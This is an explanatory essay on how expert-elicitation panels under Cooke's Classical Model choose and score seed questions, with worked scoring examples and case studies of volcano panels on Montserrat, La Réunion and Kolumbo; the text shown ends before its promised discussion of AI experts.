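# How expert panels on ice sheets, volcanoes and new pathogens chose their calibration questions, and what that suggests for experts on advanced AI

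## How seed questions are used to weight experts

Structured expert judgment is a formal procedure for getting probability judgments from experts and combining them. Public bodies use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans, the sea-level rise from a melting ice sheet or the length of a volcano's next eruption. Colson and Cooke recount in *Expert Elicitation* (2018) that when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission first tried to standardise the practice in 1975, its experts differed widely. Anyone who convenes a panel therefore needs a rule for combining conflicting answers into one.

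The Classical Model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, weights experts by testing them. Each expert answers two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the panel exists to answer, and nobody knows their true values. Seed questions have answers that the organisers know, or will soon learn, but the experts do not. How well an expert does on the seed questions determines how much their answers to the target questions count. *Elicitation in the classical model* (Quigley, Colson and colleagues, 2018) reports that well over 200 panels had used the method by 2018. Cooke and his collaborators advocate the method and also wrote much of the guidance on it.

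### Why organisers test experts

An alternative is to weight all experts equally. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, accept equal weights as the default "in the absence of something better", but they see two drawbacks. One expert whose views lie far from the rest can shift the whole result, even if that expert has no record of being right. And as the panel grows, the combined distribution can become too wide to be of much use to a decision maker.

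There is poor evidence for weighting experts by reputation, even though experts in a small field know one another's work. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of their peers tracked years of experience and publication record, but not performance on questions with known answers. They also examined 33 panels that used the Classical Model between 2006 and March 2015. All of the experts had standing in their fields, but only 87 of some 320 scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and about a third scored below 0.0001. A publication record is mainly evidence that an expert knows the subject, which is evidently a separate skill from knowing how unsure to be about it.

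There is also a political argument for combining experts' answers by a fixed rule. A decision maker who relies on one favoured expert may be accused of partiality, and neutral experts are hard to find because experts have employers and careers. Cooke and Goossens propose that the interested parties commit to a rule before they see any result. A party who dislikes the outcome must then explain what was wrong with the rule and why they accepted it. This works only if the parties find the rule reasonable at the outset, and a rule based on seed questions is reasonable only if those questions are relevant to the target questions.

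### Scoring statistical accuracy

The expert answers each question with a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Quigley and colleagues give the example of the temperature in Toronto at noon on 15 September next year. An expert who answers 10, 13 and 20 degrees Celsius sees a 5% chance of a reading below 10, a 50% chance of one below 13 and a 5% chance of one above 20. The three numbers divide the scale into four intervals, to which the expert assigns the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

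Those probabilities are the same for every question, whatever its units, so the organisers can lump together temperatures, fish catches and death rates. They count how often the true answers to the n seeds landed in each of the four intervals and write the observed shares as s. They then compute

$$2n\,I(s,p) = 2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where I(s, p) is the relative information of s with respect to p, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of shares agree and grows as they part. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent of one another, then for large n the whole quantity follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the p-value: the chance that an expert with correct probabilities would show a mismatch at least this large through bad luck.

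In a hypothetical example, experts A and B each answer ten seed questions. One true value falls below A's 5th percentile, four fall between the 5th and the 50th, four between the 50th and the 95th, and one above the 95th. A's shares are therefore (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1). The relative information is 0.044, and multiplying it by 20 gives a test quantity of 0.89. The p-value, which is the chance that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 0.89, is about 0.83. B's counts are three, two, two and three, so the shares are (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). The relative information is 0.75, the test quantity is 15.0, and the p-value is about 0.002. B was overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside ranges in which B had claimed 90% confidence.

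A's 0.83 is the best score that anyone can get with ten seeds, because a perfect match would need half a seed in each tail. *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) points out that a score of 1 requires at least twenty seeds. It also shows that experts with quite different scores may differ very little in their answers. Suppose a third expert gives the same outer bounds as A, but several of this expert's medians equal the true values. The formula counts a true value equal to the median in the lower interval, so the shares become (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) and the score drops to 0.39. Hanea and Nane conclude that nobody should call A the better calibrated of the two, but if both were equally informative, A would still get about twice the weight.

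Luck also affects which expert scores higher. Quigley and colleagues simulated 10,000 contests, each on ten seeds, between a perfectly calibrated expert and a somewhat overconfident one, for whom the true value fell in the tails 30% of the time instead of 10%. The calibrated expert won 75% of the contests. In half of them the margin was more than 2.5 to 1, and in a tenth it was more than 87 to 1. Ten seeds therefore usually put the better expert ahead, but fail to do so about a quarter of the time. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, grants that ten seeds pick out only gross differences, but argues that panels usually contain gross differences and that more questions would tire the experts.

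The formula assumes that seeds are independent, and this assumption should be questioned more often. If five of ten seeds come from one very unusual season, an expert who reasonably failed to foresee the season will miss all five, and the formula will count that one surprise as five separate errors. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) derives the distribution of the score in such cases and finds that when seeds are positively dependent, the usual p-values penalize accurate experts too heavily. The 1999 guide had already recommended taking seeds from enough separate experiments to avoid this problem, but a panel with few data sources will struggle to do so.

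### From two scores to a weighted pool

Scoring experts on accuracy alone would reward vague answers. An expert can include nearly every true value by giving enormous ranges, or can match the expected shares with ranges too wide to be useful. The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution.

The Toronto example shows the calculation. Three experts give (0, 13, 40), (0, 37, 40) and (10, 13, 20). Their answers run from 0 to 40 degrees, and the organisers add 10% at each end, so the range is −4 to 44. A flat distribution spreads its probability evenly over those 48 degrees. For each of an expert's four intervals, the organisers multiply the expert's probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the flat distribution's probability, then add up the four results. The expert who answered (10, 13, 20) put 45% of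 the probability between 10 and 13 degrees, where the flat distribution has about 6%, and scores 1.19. The first expert's distribution is nearly flat and scores 0.08. The second has the same outer bounds as the first but scores 0.60, because the high median puts 45% of the probability into three degrees. The calculation doesn't need the true value, though the organisers widen the range to include it where it is known. An expert's score also depends on the rest of the panel, since everyone's answers help to set the range.

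The organisers multiply each expert's average informativeness over the seeds by the expert's statistical accuracy, then rescale the results so that the weights add up to one. In practice accuracy affects the weights far more, because within a panel informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three and accuracy by several orders of magnitude. If A and B are equally informative, A gets 99.8% of the weight and B gets 0.2%. If B's ranges are narrow enough to make B three times as informative, B's share rises only to about 0.6%, so an overconfident expert gains little weight by giving even narrower ranges.

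Experts who score below a cutoff then get no weight. With a cutoff of 0.01, B gets none and the pool consists only of A. The cutoff is there to make the scoring rule proper, which means that experts expect to score best by stating what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if experts were scored by the probability they had given to whatever happened, they would do best to put all their probability on the most likely outcome. The product of accuracy and informativeness is proper in the long run, over many questions, provided that experts below some minimum accuracy get no weight.

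The theory doesn't specify where the minimum should lie, and Cooke describes three practices. Organisers may use a conventional threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01. They may set it so low that everyone keeps some weight. Or they may try each possible cutoff and keep the one whose pool, scored as if it were another expert, gets the highest combined score on the seeds. That last practice typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight, which clients find hard to accept. Colson's training slides, *How to conduct a classical model study* (2016), list a complaint about paying for an expert who then gets no weight. The standard answer is that the experts who keep weight often already cover what the others would have added, and that everyone's answers still help to set the ranges.

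The pool is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrates it with two experts whose weights are 0.3 and 0.7. If the first gives a 50% chance that some quantity lies below 1 metre and the second gives 95%, the pooled probability is 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.95, or about 82%. The organisers repeat this at every value to get the full distribution for a target question, then read off the pooled quantiles. In a common variant, the weights change from question to question, so an expert who gives wide ranges on an unfamiliar item counts for less on that item.

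A panel on the North American Great Lakes illustrates how much weighting can change the result. Nine specialists estimated how species brought in by ships had affected fishing and other benefits of the lakes, and they also answered thirteen seed questions. Colson and Cooke report that the specialists' accuracy scores on the seeds ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. The optimised pool used two of the nine. Its medians were close to those of the equal-weight pool, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider. On the seeds, the optimised pool scored 0.93 for accuracy and the equal-weight pool 0.04. The same seeds set the weights, so some of this advantage is built in, and critics dispute how much of it remains on new questions.

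### Four kinds of seed

Cooke classifies seed questions by subject and by timing. A domain seed is about the same kind of quantity as the targets, while an adjacent seed is about a related quantity in the experts' field. A prediction seed is about something that someone will measure soon after the session, while a retrodiction seed is about something already measured. Three of the examples here follow Hanea and Nane, and the adjacent prediction is a hypothetical variation on their oyster case.

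| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain** | The recent share of unvaccinated children in Europe, from a report due next month, for a panel asked about that share in 2030 | *Salmonella* cases in past outbreaks in several Dutch provinces, from confidential reports, for a panel asked about cases in the same provinces |
| **Adjacent** | The result of a trial still under way on one oyster parasite, for a panel asked about a different parasite | The measured effect of a parasite on one oyster species, for a panel asked about its effect on another species |

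Cooke and Goossens rank domain predictions highest and adjacent retrodictions lowest, with the other two kinds tied in between. They call this "a crude evaluation". Hanea and Nane keep the order and describe adjacent retrodictions as a last resort. Predictions are attractive because nobody can remember or look up a number that does not exist yet, so experts have to answer with the same kind of ignorance they have about the target questions.

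The table's categories are not sharply defined. Under the 1999 definition, the true value of a prediction seed does not exist when the expert answers, but in the vaccination example the children had already had or missed their injections and only the report was outstanding. Definitions of "domain" also vary. Quigley and colleagues include anything in the same field of expertise or in the same physical units as the targets. Hanea and Nane are stricter and would count the provincial seeds as adjacent if the *Salmonella* panel had to judge national cases instead of provincial ones. On panels that mix disciplines, the same seed can be domain for the epidemiologist and adjacent for the food-safety inspector. A "domain" label in a published study is therefore worth checking against the actual questions.

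### Rules for writing seeds

The first rule is that seed questions must come from the experts' field. Almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, do not work. Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment that compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers were better calibrated and more informative on technical items, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge, so a general-knowledge quiz would not have detected the teachers' expertise. As a loose test, Cooke and Goossens consider a seed usable if the expert could make an educated guess. When a panel spans several subfields, they want at least ten seeds for each.

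The expert must also not know the answer. This pulls against the first rule, because people who work in a small field tend to have seen its data. Quigley and colleagues list four places to look:

- measurements that someone will make during the study, such as next year's count of a fish species in Lake Erie;
- results that exist but remain unpublished, such as the nitrogen that ran off a monitored patch of land in one rainstorm;
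- unfamiliar corners of well-known databases, such as the average vocabulary score among first-born children in a long-running American survey;
- comparisons across datasets, such as the number of days in a year on which at least one of several London stations recorded particle pollution above a set level.

Prediction seeds can only come from measurements that have not yet been made. The database questions have a different weakness, because a researcher may know a great deal about breastfeeding and child development and still have little idea how often test scores are missing from one survey. These questions test whether experts widen their ranges when they don't know the answer, which is part of what the organisers want to know, but they are a poor test of how well the experts know their subject.

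The last rule is clear wording. If two experts read a question differently, their scores partly reflect that difference. The guides recommend a trial run with one or two specialists who will not sit on the panel, and questions about observable quantities in the units that experts normally use. Hanea and Nane add that seeds should take exactly the same form as the targets, because skill at one task may not transfer to another. They cite a couple of studies in which people who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. They also recommend that seeds combine several sources of uncertainty, as targets usually do, instead of testing recall of a single fact. Cooke's 1991 book recommended eight to ten seeds, while Hanea and Nane argue for at least fifteen when a panel has up to 35 targets and a full day to work in. They acknowledge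 that this number comes from experience and that no proper study of expert fatigue supports it.

### Hazards with no track record

A domain prediction seed needs a quantity of the same kind as the target that someone will measure within weeks or months. The Great Lakes panel's targets included fish landings in 2025, and its seed questions were about landings in 2006, for which figures appeared in government reports after the experts had answered. A hazard with little or no history has no such quantity. Ice sheets do not collapse every year, a submarine volcano can stay quiet for centuries, and a virus first seen last month has no previous seasons. Organisers instead use smaller or shorter-term changes in the same system, past events elsewhere, or related hazards that are better known.

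Cooke and Goossens defend this by noting that many targets are unmeasurable only because of their scale. Nobody can measure some processes over long distances or times, but researchers may have measured them over short ones, and those results can serve as seeds. Quigley and colleagues go further, arguing that if a field is scientific, its experts' judgments must rest on observations, and a capable analyst can turn those observations into seed questions. They suspect that people who say seeds were impossible in their case may have lacked such an analyst. This is a good argument that seeds exist, but a much weaker one that they are relevant, since a field can have many measurements but none of the event that people fear.

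The 1999 guide says that using adjacent retrodictions rests on the supposition that performance on them goes with performance on the targets, and that there was "no direct proof of this supposition at present". The indirect support was that more experienced people did better on adjacent retrodictions but no better on general knowledge. Quigley and colleagues add that people who are well calibrated on domain seeds are usually well calibrated on adjacent ones too, but they base this on practical experience and some unpublished tests. However, the 1999 guide also reports that, over six years of Dutch weather forecasts, forecasters were much better calibrated up to twelve hours ahead than beyond. If calibration can worsen within a day or so in a field with constant feedback, a good score on next year's measurements is weak evidence of how well an expert can forecast the next century.

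The organisers of such a panel therefore have to justify their seeds to people outside it. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers will reject the weights if they do not see performance on the seeds as a guide to performance on the targets. Choosing seeds on the same subject as the targets is not enough to meet that objection. Quigley and colleagues set a harder standard, that seeds should prompt the same habits of judgment as the targets. A glaciologist may predict next year's ice loss by extending a trend, but have to judge a collapse by reasoning about a mechanism that no instrument has recorded in action. If the seeds were about next year's ice loss, the experts who are best at extending trends would get the most weight on the question about collapse.

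## Eruption crisis panels: Montserrat from 1995 and the Piton de la Fournaise exercise of 2021

Volcanologists took up scored elicitation after a public quarrel. In 1976 the volcano on Guadeloupe, a French island in the Eastern Caribbean, became abnormally restless. An eruption in 1902 had killed as many as 29,000 people on the nearby French island of Martinique, and the authorities put avoiding casualties above almost everything else. They evacuated a large population for several months, but the expected eruption never came. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, recounts how the scientists argued with one another, with journalists and with politicians during the crisis. Afterwards critics, including other scientists, attacked their advice, and volcanology lost credibility.

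In 1994 Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo proposed that scientists at a restless volcano should give their opinions through the Classical Model, which Cooke's group had developed for the European Space Agency. One attraction was that people who answer individually and in partial confidence can state views they might hold back in front of colleagues or politicians. Another was that weighting opinions by score lets junior scientists and local technicians influence the result, whereas a traditional hierarchy would probably have disregarded their views.

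Within about a year, in July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat began to vent steam after some 400 years of quiet. The volcano takes up about a third of the island, which covers only 80 square kilometres and then had about 12,000 residents. It became one of the most closely monitored volcanoes in the world, but the scientists there still disagreed widely about what it would do next, and the team's membership kept changing. They adopted the procedure, which no one had used in a volcanic emergency before.

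### From probabilities to casualty estimates

The first elicitations took place in August and September 1995. The questions followed an event tree, a diagram whose branches show the ways the eruption might develop. The panel considered whether the unrest would die away or magma would reach the surface, and, if magma came, whether it would first appear as a slowly growing lava dome or in an explosion. It also considered whether pyroclastic flows, avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path, would stay in the Tar River valley or run north or west. The panel gave each branch a probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that outcome.

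Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) describes one of the early rounds. Five scientists in the UK and ten observatory staff took part. Their mean estimate of the eruption's duration was 2.4 years, and the range extended to about 50 years. The observatory warned readers not to take the mean literally and called the method "experimental". This caution was sensible, since lava kept erupting in episodes until February 2010.

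In June 1997 a pyroclastic flow on Montserrat killed nineteen people inside the exclusion zone. The first full risk assessment from the Montserrat Volcano Observatory came out of a meeting in Antigua that December. A risk panel, and from 2003 a Scientific Advisory Committee, then repeated the exercise, usually every six months. According to *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015), a meeting typically considered 10 to 30 scenarios, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast, and judged the chance of each over the next year. If a significant event happened in the meantime, the assessment lapsed and the scientists had to update it.

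*Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) gives a typical question: given current conditions, what is the probability that the first significant development within the next year will be a resumption of lava extrusion? The pooled median was 34.1%, with a range from 6.3% to 66.1%.

The analysts used these distributions in a Monte Carlo simulation of many possible courses of the eruption. Each run drew values for the uncertain quantities from their distributions, worked out which areas a hazard would reach and estimated how many people it would kill. Together the runs produced a curve showing the chance of at least one death, at least ten, at least a hundred and so on. The analysts could redraw the curve with a larger exclusion zone to see how much risk an evacuation would remove, or compare it with the curves for hurricanes and earthquakes. They also calculated the annual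 chance that a resident of each zone would be killed. Aspinall and Wadge found most boundary changes consistent with the assessed risk but could trace few if any to a specific piece of advice, so it is hard to say how much the advice changed decisions.

### Seed questions from the first weeks

All of this depended on a small set of seed questions that, in Aspinall's words, was "hastily drawn up in the first weeks of the crisis". The questions were meant to test how people reasoned about volcanic hazards, not how much volcanology they knew. Aspinall describes two, one about the percentage of volcano deaths worldwide that pyroclastic flows had caused and the other about the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation. The main published accounts do not list the rest.

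Both examples are retrodictions and at best adjacent to the targets. They concern the consequences of past eruptions elsewhere, while the panels had to judge what one volcano would do next. An expert could be good at judging the history of volcanic disasters but poor at judging when a lava dome will collapse. The organisers had little time to find anything better, and in July 1995 nobody had measurements of a modern eruption on Montserrat to ask about. They had less excuse later, because the observatory was soon measuring dome growth, earthquakes and gas every week, and any of these could have supplied domain prediction seeds.

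The original questions stayed in use. By 2006 more than seventy scientists and technical staff had worked at the observatory, and nearly all of them had taken part in elicitations and answered those questions. Everyone's scores were comparable because newcomers took the same test as the original staff. But answers can circulate within a team that works closely together, and a score from 1995 may no longer be accurate for someone who has since watched an eruption for ten years. Neither Aspinall's 2013 slides nor the 2015 case history mentions a new set of questions for the later committee.

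The number of seeds was also small. Cooke and Goossens, in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, list eight seeds for a first Montserrat panel of 11 experts and five for a follow-up file covering 77 people. They do not explain whether the five came from the original eight. They compare the optimised performance weights with equal weights:

| | Experts | Seeds | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Informativeness, performance weights | Informativeness, equal weights |
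|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 11 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.91 | 0.82 |
| Follow-up | 77 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 3.12 | 1.15 |

In both files the optimised pool was a single expert. The gap in accuracy in the follow-up means very little, because five seeds allow only a few possible scores. The expert's score of 0.61 corresponds to one true value outside the expert's 90% range and the other four split evenly around the medians. The equal-weight pool's score of 0.39 corresponds to all five true values inside its ranges, but four of them on the same side of the medians. The expert therefore scored higher despite missing a value that the pool's range included. The more meaningful difference is that the expert's ranges were much narrower, and five questions are too few to show whether such confidence was justified.

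*Performance-based expert judgement* (Aspinall, 2005) explains that the volcano work typically used a low "calibration power" to limit the spread of the weights, so the observatory's forecasts did not depend on one person. The organisers multiply the test quantity by a number below one before they look up the p-value, as if the experts had answered fewer seed questions. For the hypothetical experts A and B of the previous section, the test quantities were 0.89 and 15.0, and A got 99.8% of the weight. With a power of 0.33, the quantities fall to 0.29 and 4.95, the p-values become about 0.96 and 0.18, and A's share drops to roughly 85%. Among the Montserrat staff, the same power cut the ratio between the highest and lowest weights from 48,000 to 1 to about 27 to 1.

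Aspinall's practical reason for this is that the people who commission an elicitation find flatter weights more tolerable. Flatter weights widen the pooled distribution, because experts with extreme views keep more influence, but he regards the result as a fair picture of the disagreement. He also concedes that scoring experts is harder to justify in volcanology than in a field such as meteorology, and suggests that flatter weights partly answer this worry. They do so only by making the seed questions matter less. If those questions were irrelevant, flatter weights would reduce the harm, but the remaining differences between experts' weights would still be arbitrary.

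A further difficulty is that the seeds and most of the targets asked for different kinds of answer. The seeds asked for quantities, such as a percentage of deaths, whose true values could be checked against an expert's range. Most of the targets asked for the probability of a single event. At the end of the year, people know whether the lava has resumed, but they cannot observe a "true" probability to compare with the range from 6.3% to 66.1%. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, make a similar point about how hard it is to establish calibration for one-off events.

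Their survey also suggests that volcanologists find such probabilities difficult. Scientists at volcano observatories estimated the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano within 3, 30 and 300 years. They also gave the period within which they considered an eruption certain and the period within which they gave it at least an even chance. Of the 70 respondents in the consistency analysis, 71% gave answers that conflicted with each other in some way. The survey was informal, and trained panellists in a real crisis may do better. Still, seed questions about quantities would not have shown which of the Montserrat experts had this problem.

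### Checking the forecasts against events

The Montserrat panel is unusual among those on rare hazards because the answers to many of its target questions later became known. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory made an informal check as early as March 1997. The scientists had expected an unstable crater wall to crumble slowly over three months, and it did. Early assessments had put the chance of a significant explosive eruption at 10%, and one occurred on 17 September 1996. That one eruption does not show that the forecast was bad, but the observatory admitted that nobody had recognised the build-up to it.

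A larger check used the Brier score, which weather forecasters use to judge probabilities. If a panel gives event k a probability f, and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score over n forecasts is

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(f_k-o_k)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier Skill Score compares the result with that of a reference forecast:

$$BSS = \frac{BS_{ref}-BS}{BS_{ref}}$$

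The skill score equals 1 for perfect forecasts and is negative when the panel does worse than the reference. Aspinall reports positive skill for 84 of 110 Montserrat forecasts, or 76%. He classed 75 of the forecasts as life-critical, and 61 of those had positive skill. That is 81%, though he gives the figure as 83%, as do Aspinall and Wadge. Some of the 14 failures concerned important life-threatening scenarios, which Aspinall takes as a sign that the panel had been cautious. Aspinall and Wadge add that no hazard had surprised the scientists or exceeded the size or intensity they had allowed for.

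This is better evidence than most expert panels can offer, but its strength depends on the reference forecast, which Aspinall and Wadge describe only as an "uninformed" baseline. If that baseline was 50-50, it would score 0.25 whatever happened, and the panel's 34.1% for a resumption of lava would have a skill score of 0.53 if no lava came and −0.74 if it did. Every forecast on the correct side of 50% would count as skilful, so a panel could do well just by calling rare disasters unlikely. A baseline built from the record of similar volcanoes would have been a harder test. The 110 forecasts also concern related events at a single volcano, so they amount to fewer than 110 independent trials.

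The most important comparison for choosing seed questions is missing, because the published scores are for the committee's pooled forecasts. Neither the slides nor the case history reports whether the experts with high seed scores were also the better forecasters, or whether an equal-weight pool would have done worse. Anyone who holds the individual answers could calculate a Brier score for each expert over the scenarios they judged and compare it with that expert's seed score. This would show whether doing well on a question about past deaths from pyroclastic flows is related to skill in forecasting a dome collapse. The committee held its thirtieth meeting in November 2025, when activity was still low, according to Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025). If it has kept making yearly forecasts, those from this long quiet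 period could be tested too.

### An imagined eruption on La Réunion

Piton de la Fournaise, on the French island of La Réunion, has a much richer eruption record than Montserrat had in 1995. It has erupted about twice a year since 1935, but nearly all of these eruptions were inside an uninhabited caldera, a large volcanic depression. Between the founding of the local observatory in 1979 and April 2021, 81 eruptions occurred inside the caldera and two outside it. Tadini, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Structured elicitation of expert judgement in real-time eruption scenarios*, asked experts about an eruption outside the caldera, with a vent opening just above La Plaine des Palmistes, a municipality of about 6,000 people.

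Twenty-eight experts from nine countries completed the exercise by video call on 13 April 2021. They included university scientists, observatory staff, doctoral students, civil protection officers and a retired journalist. Only nine had taken part in an elicitation before. The organisers issued four bulletins in the observatory's usual format, covering the imagined crisis from the first earthquakes to a day after the eruption began. After each bulletin, the experts had 20 minutes to answer three questions. They estimated, among other things, the chance of an eruption within six hours, the length of the fissure, how long lava would take to reach the town and the chance that it would reach the sea.

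Before that, the experts had spent 45 minutes on 16 seed questions, which the organisers published with the study. Fourteen were about the island's topography and population and the volcano's past eruptions, and two were about lava eruptions and remote sensing more generally. These seeds were much closer to the target questions than the two known Montserrat questions were, since the shape of the ground and the behaviour of past flows help determine where lava goes and how fast. The experts had heard presentations on the volcano's recent eruptions, though the organisers say these did not directly give away the answers. Nobody could supervise 28 people in their own offices, so the organisers had to trust them to obey the ban on looking things up.

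After seeing the answers, the organisers dropped one of the two general questions. The responses were widely scattered, and the organisers thought the question might describe an extreme case too different from Piton de la Fournaise. They note that excluding a few problematic seed questions is normal practice, and that the group's performance improved significantly without this one. The choice is debatable, because the exercise was about an eruption unlike those the experts knew, and a question about an unfamiliar case may have tested the judgement they needed. Removing a question because people did badly on it also makes the panel look better calibrated than it was.

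The weights depended heavily on the cutoff. The optimised cutoff, an accuracy score of 0.43, would have left only two experts in the pool. Tadini and colleagues chose 0.01 instead, which left eight, because they thought several people should share responsibility for judging a problem with so little data. They report that without the two best scorers, the pooled distributions would have peaked in different places.

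For most of the twelve questions, performance weights and equal weights gave distributions with similar shapes and peaks, though performance weights gave more concentrated ones. The results differed on four questions, but on two of these the main peak shifted only slightly. The other two concerned the chance of no eruption within a week and the chance of an eruption within six hours. On the six-hour question, the performance-weighted distribution had one peak near 20% and another near 90%. The lower peak came mainly from a group of four that included civil protection officers, and the higher one from the university and observatory scientists. The paper's table gives a pooled median of 41%, while its discussion gives 62%, but an official would learn little from either number about a panel split in this way.

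Their scores on the seed questions gave the four experts a large influence on the weighted pool. Knowledge of the island's terrain, population and eruption history is plausibly relevant to forecasting how far lava will travel, but it is less obviously a good basis for deciding whose view should prevail on whether earthquakes under a town will lead to an eruption that day. When experts split like this, Tadini and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers the equal-weight or subgroup results alongside the weighted ones. They also accept that better seed questions could test how experts reason about the probabilities of one-off events. Three of their questions had attempted this by requiring experts to turn quantities into probabilities.

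The experts' habits showed in other ways. When the second bulletin placed the earthquakes beyond the edge of the observatory's standard map, one participant asked whether the map was wrong. The upper estimate for the fissure's length was about 17 kilometres, which is closer to events in Iceland and Hawaii than to anything usual at Piton de la Fournaise. Specialists on Icelandic and Hawaiian volcanoes had given talks in the preceding days. Tadini and colleagues suspect that 81 routine eruptions had shaped the local team's thinking. People who knew those eruptions well would tend to score higher on seed questions drawn from them, even though the scenario departed from the routine. The eruption was imaginary, so there is no outcome to show whether they were the right people to favour.

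Tadini and colleagues propose scoring experts once or twice a year while the volcano is quiet, so that the scores are ready for a real crisis. This would avoid the haste of 1995 and let organisers replace old questions. It would take a lot of work, since preparing the twelve target questions for this exercise alone took a year.

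## A submarine volcano: the Kolumbo panel of 2023

Kolumbo is a submarine volcano about 7 kilometres north-east of the Greek island of Santorini. When it last erupted, in 1650, it sent a tsunami onto the surrounding coasts and a cloud of poisonous gas over the island. The gas killed up to 40 people on Santorini, according to *Dynamics, scaling analysis, and hazard assessment of volcanic gas clouds*. Far more people would be at risk now, because Santorini may hold more than 80,000 people in the tourist season, according to *Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field*, a risk assessment from 2025. In the simulations of *Scenario-based tsunami hazard assessment at Kolumbo volcano*, the first waves reach the nearest coast within two or three minutes.

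People planning for another eruption of Kolumbo have only one historical eruption to learn from, and much of the evidence about it is under the sea. *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece* (Bevilacqua, de’ Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, 2025) describes how 15 specialists used the Classical Model to answer 64 target questions at two workshops, on Santorini in May 2023 and in Pisa that October. The organisers included Willy Aspinall, who had helped introduce the method on Montserrat, and Alessandro Tadini, who had led the exercise on La Réunion. They published both questionnaires in full, so outsiders can compare every seed question with every target question.

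### Two workshops

Fifteen of the targets were about the 1650 eruption: how much magma came out, whether it began with a lava dome or an explosion, how high the plume rose, and what was in the gas. The other 49 were about the volcano's present state and future. They covered the chance of an eruption within 30 years, where it would break out, how long it would last and what it would do to Santorini.

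The timetable in Bevilacqua and colleagues' *Workshops agendas, Kolumbo elicitation* (2025) set aside 45 minutes on the first morning for 17 seed questions, or less than three minutes each. The scientific talks came afterwards, so the experts could not learn the answers from them, whereas on La Réunion the talks had come first. The Kolumbo experts turned to the target questions after a day and a half of talks and discussion, and saw provisional results on the third day.

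At Pisa the experts answered three more seed questions in a half-hour slot. They also answered five new target questions, all but one about sulphur dioxide, and answered 16 old ones again, some of which had caused trouble. Bevilacqua and colleagues recall in their *Extended commentary of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation* that the experts had not all understood "eruptible magma" in the same way, so the organisers invited them to revise their estimates of how much lay under the volcano.

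The organisers therefore wrote 20 seeds and dropped one, leaving 19 for scoring. Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2026) give the number as 20 in *Software-driven structured expert judgment*, which matches the questionnaires only if they counted the dropped question. Thirteen of the 15 specialists responded at both workshops. An expert who answered only at Santorini would have had at most 16 scored seeds. Nineteen is a respectable number compared with earlier volcano panels, but Hanea and Nane's advice to use at least 15 was meant for panels with no more than 35 targets.

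### The seed questions

The seeds, which Bevilacqua and colleagues list in *Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation*, fall into four groups.

| Kind of seed | Quantities the experts had to estimate |
|---|---|
| Worldwide records (3) | Average number of volcanoes erupting per year, 2000–2010; percentage of 20th-century volcano deaths up to 1980 due to gas; percentage of volcanic tsunamis due directly to submarine eruptions |
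| Findings at other volcanoes (11, one dropped) | Slope of the submarine cone at Myojinsho, Japan; distance of the magma source from the crater axis at Unzen, Japan; volume change inside Unzen relative to the lava it discharged; time that magma drained from Katmai, Alaska, in 1912 before the ground collapsed; drop of the ground at Pinatubo, Philippines, in 1991; highest cloud at Tambora, Indonesia, in the three years before its great eruption of 1815; daily sulphur dioxide from Stromboli, Italy, between explosions; tsunami run-up on Mango Island from the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga–Hunga Haʻapai; sulphur dioxide from the same eruption (dropped); percentage of underwater sound episodes at Kick 'em Jenny, in the Caribbean, with visible signs of an eruption; temperature of pyroclastic flow deposits at Mount St Helens in 1980 |
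| Local facts (4) | Earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more within 30 km of Kolumbo, 1910–2010; time that crystals spent in magma before an eruption of Santorini some 22,000 years ago; ratio of the spreads of two chemical measurements on Kolumbo pumice; effect of trimming outliers on the range of silica content at Santorini |
| Outputs of computer models (2) | Width of a gas cloud in NAME; thickness of ash fall, by weight, in Tephra2 |

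The worldwide questions were harder than they look. In one, the experts were given the catalogue's average of 15 erupting volcanoes a year for 1800–1810 and had to estimate the average for 2000–2010. The answer depends less on changes in volcanic activity than on how many more eruptions people now notice and report. An expert who understands this change in reporting is better placed to judge how complete a submarine volcano's record is likely to be.

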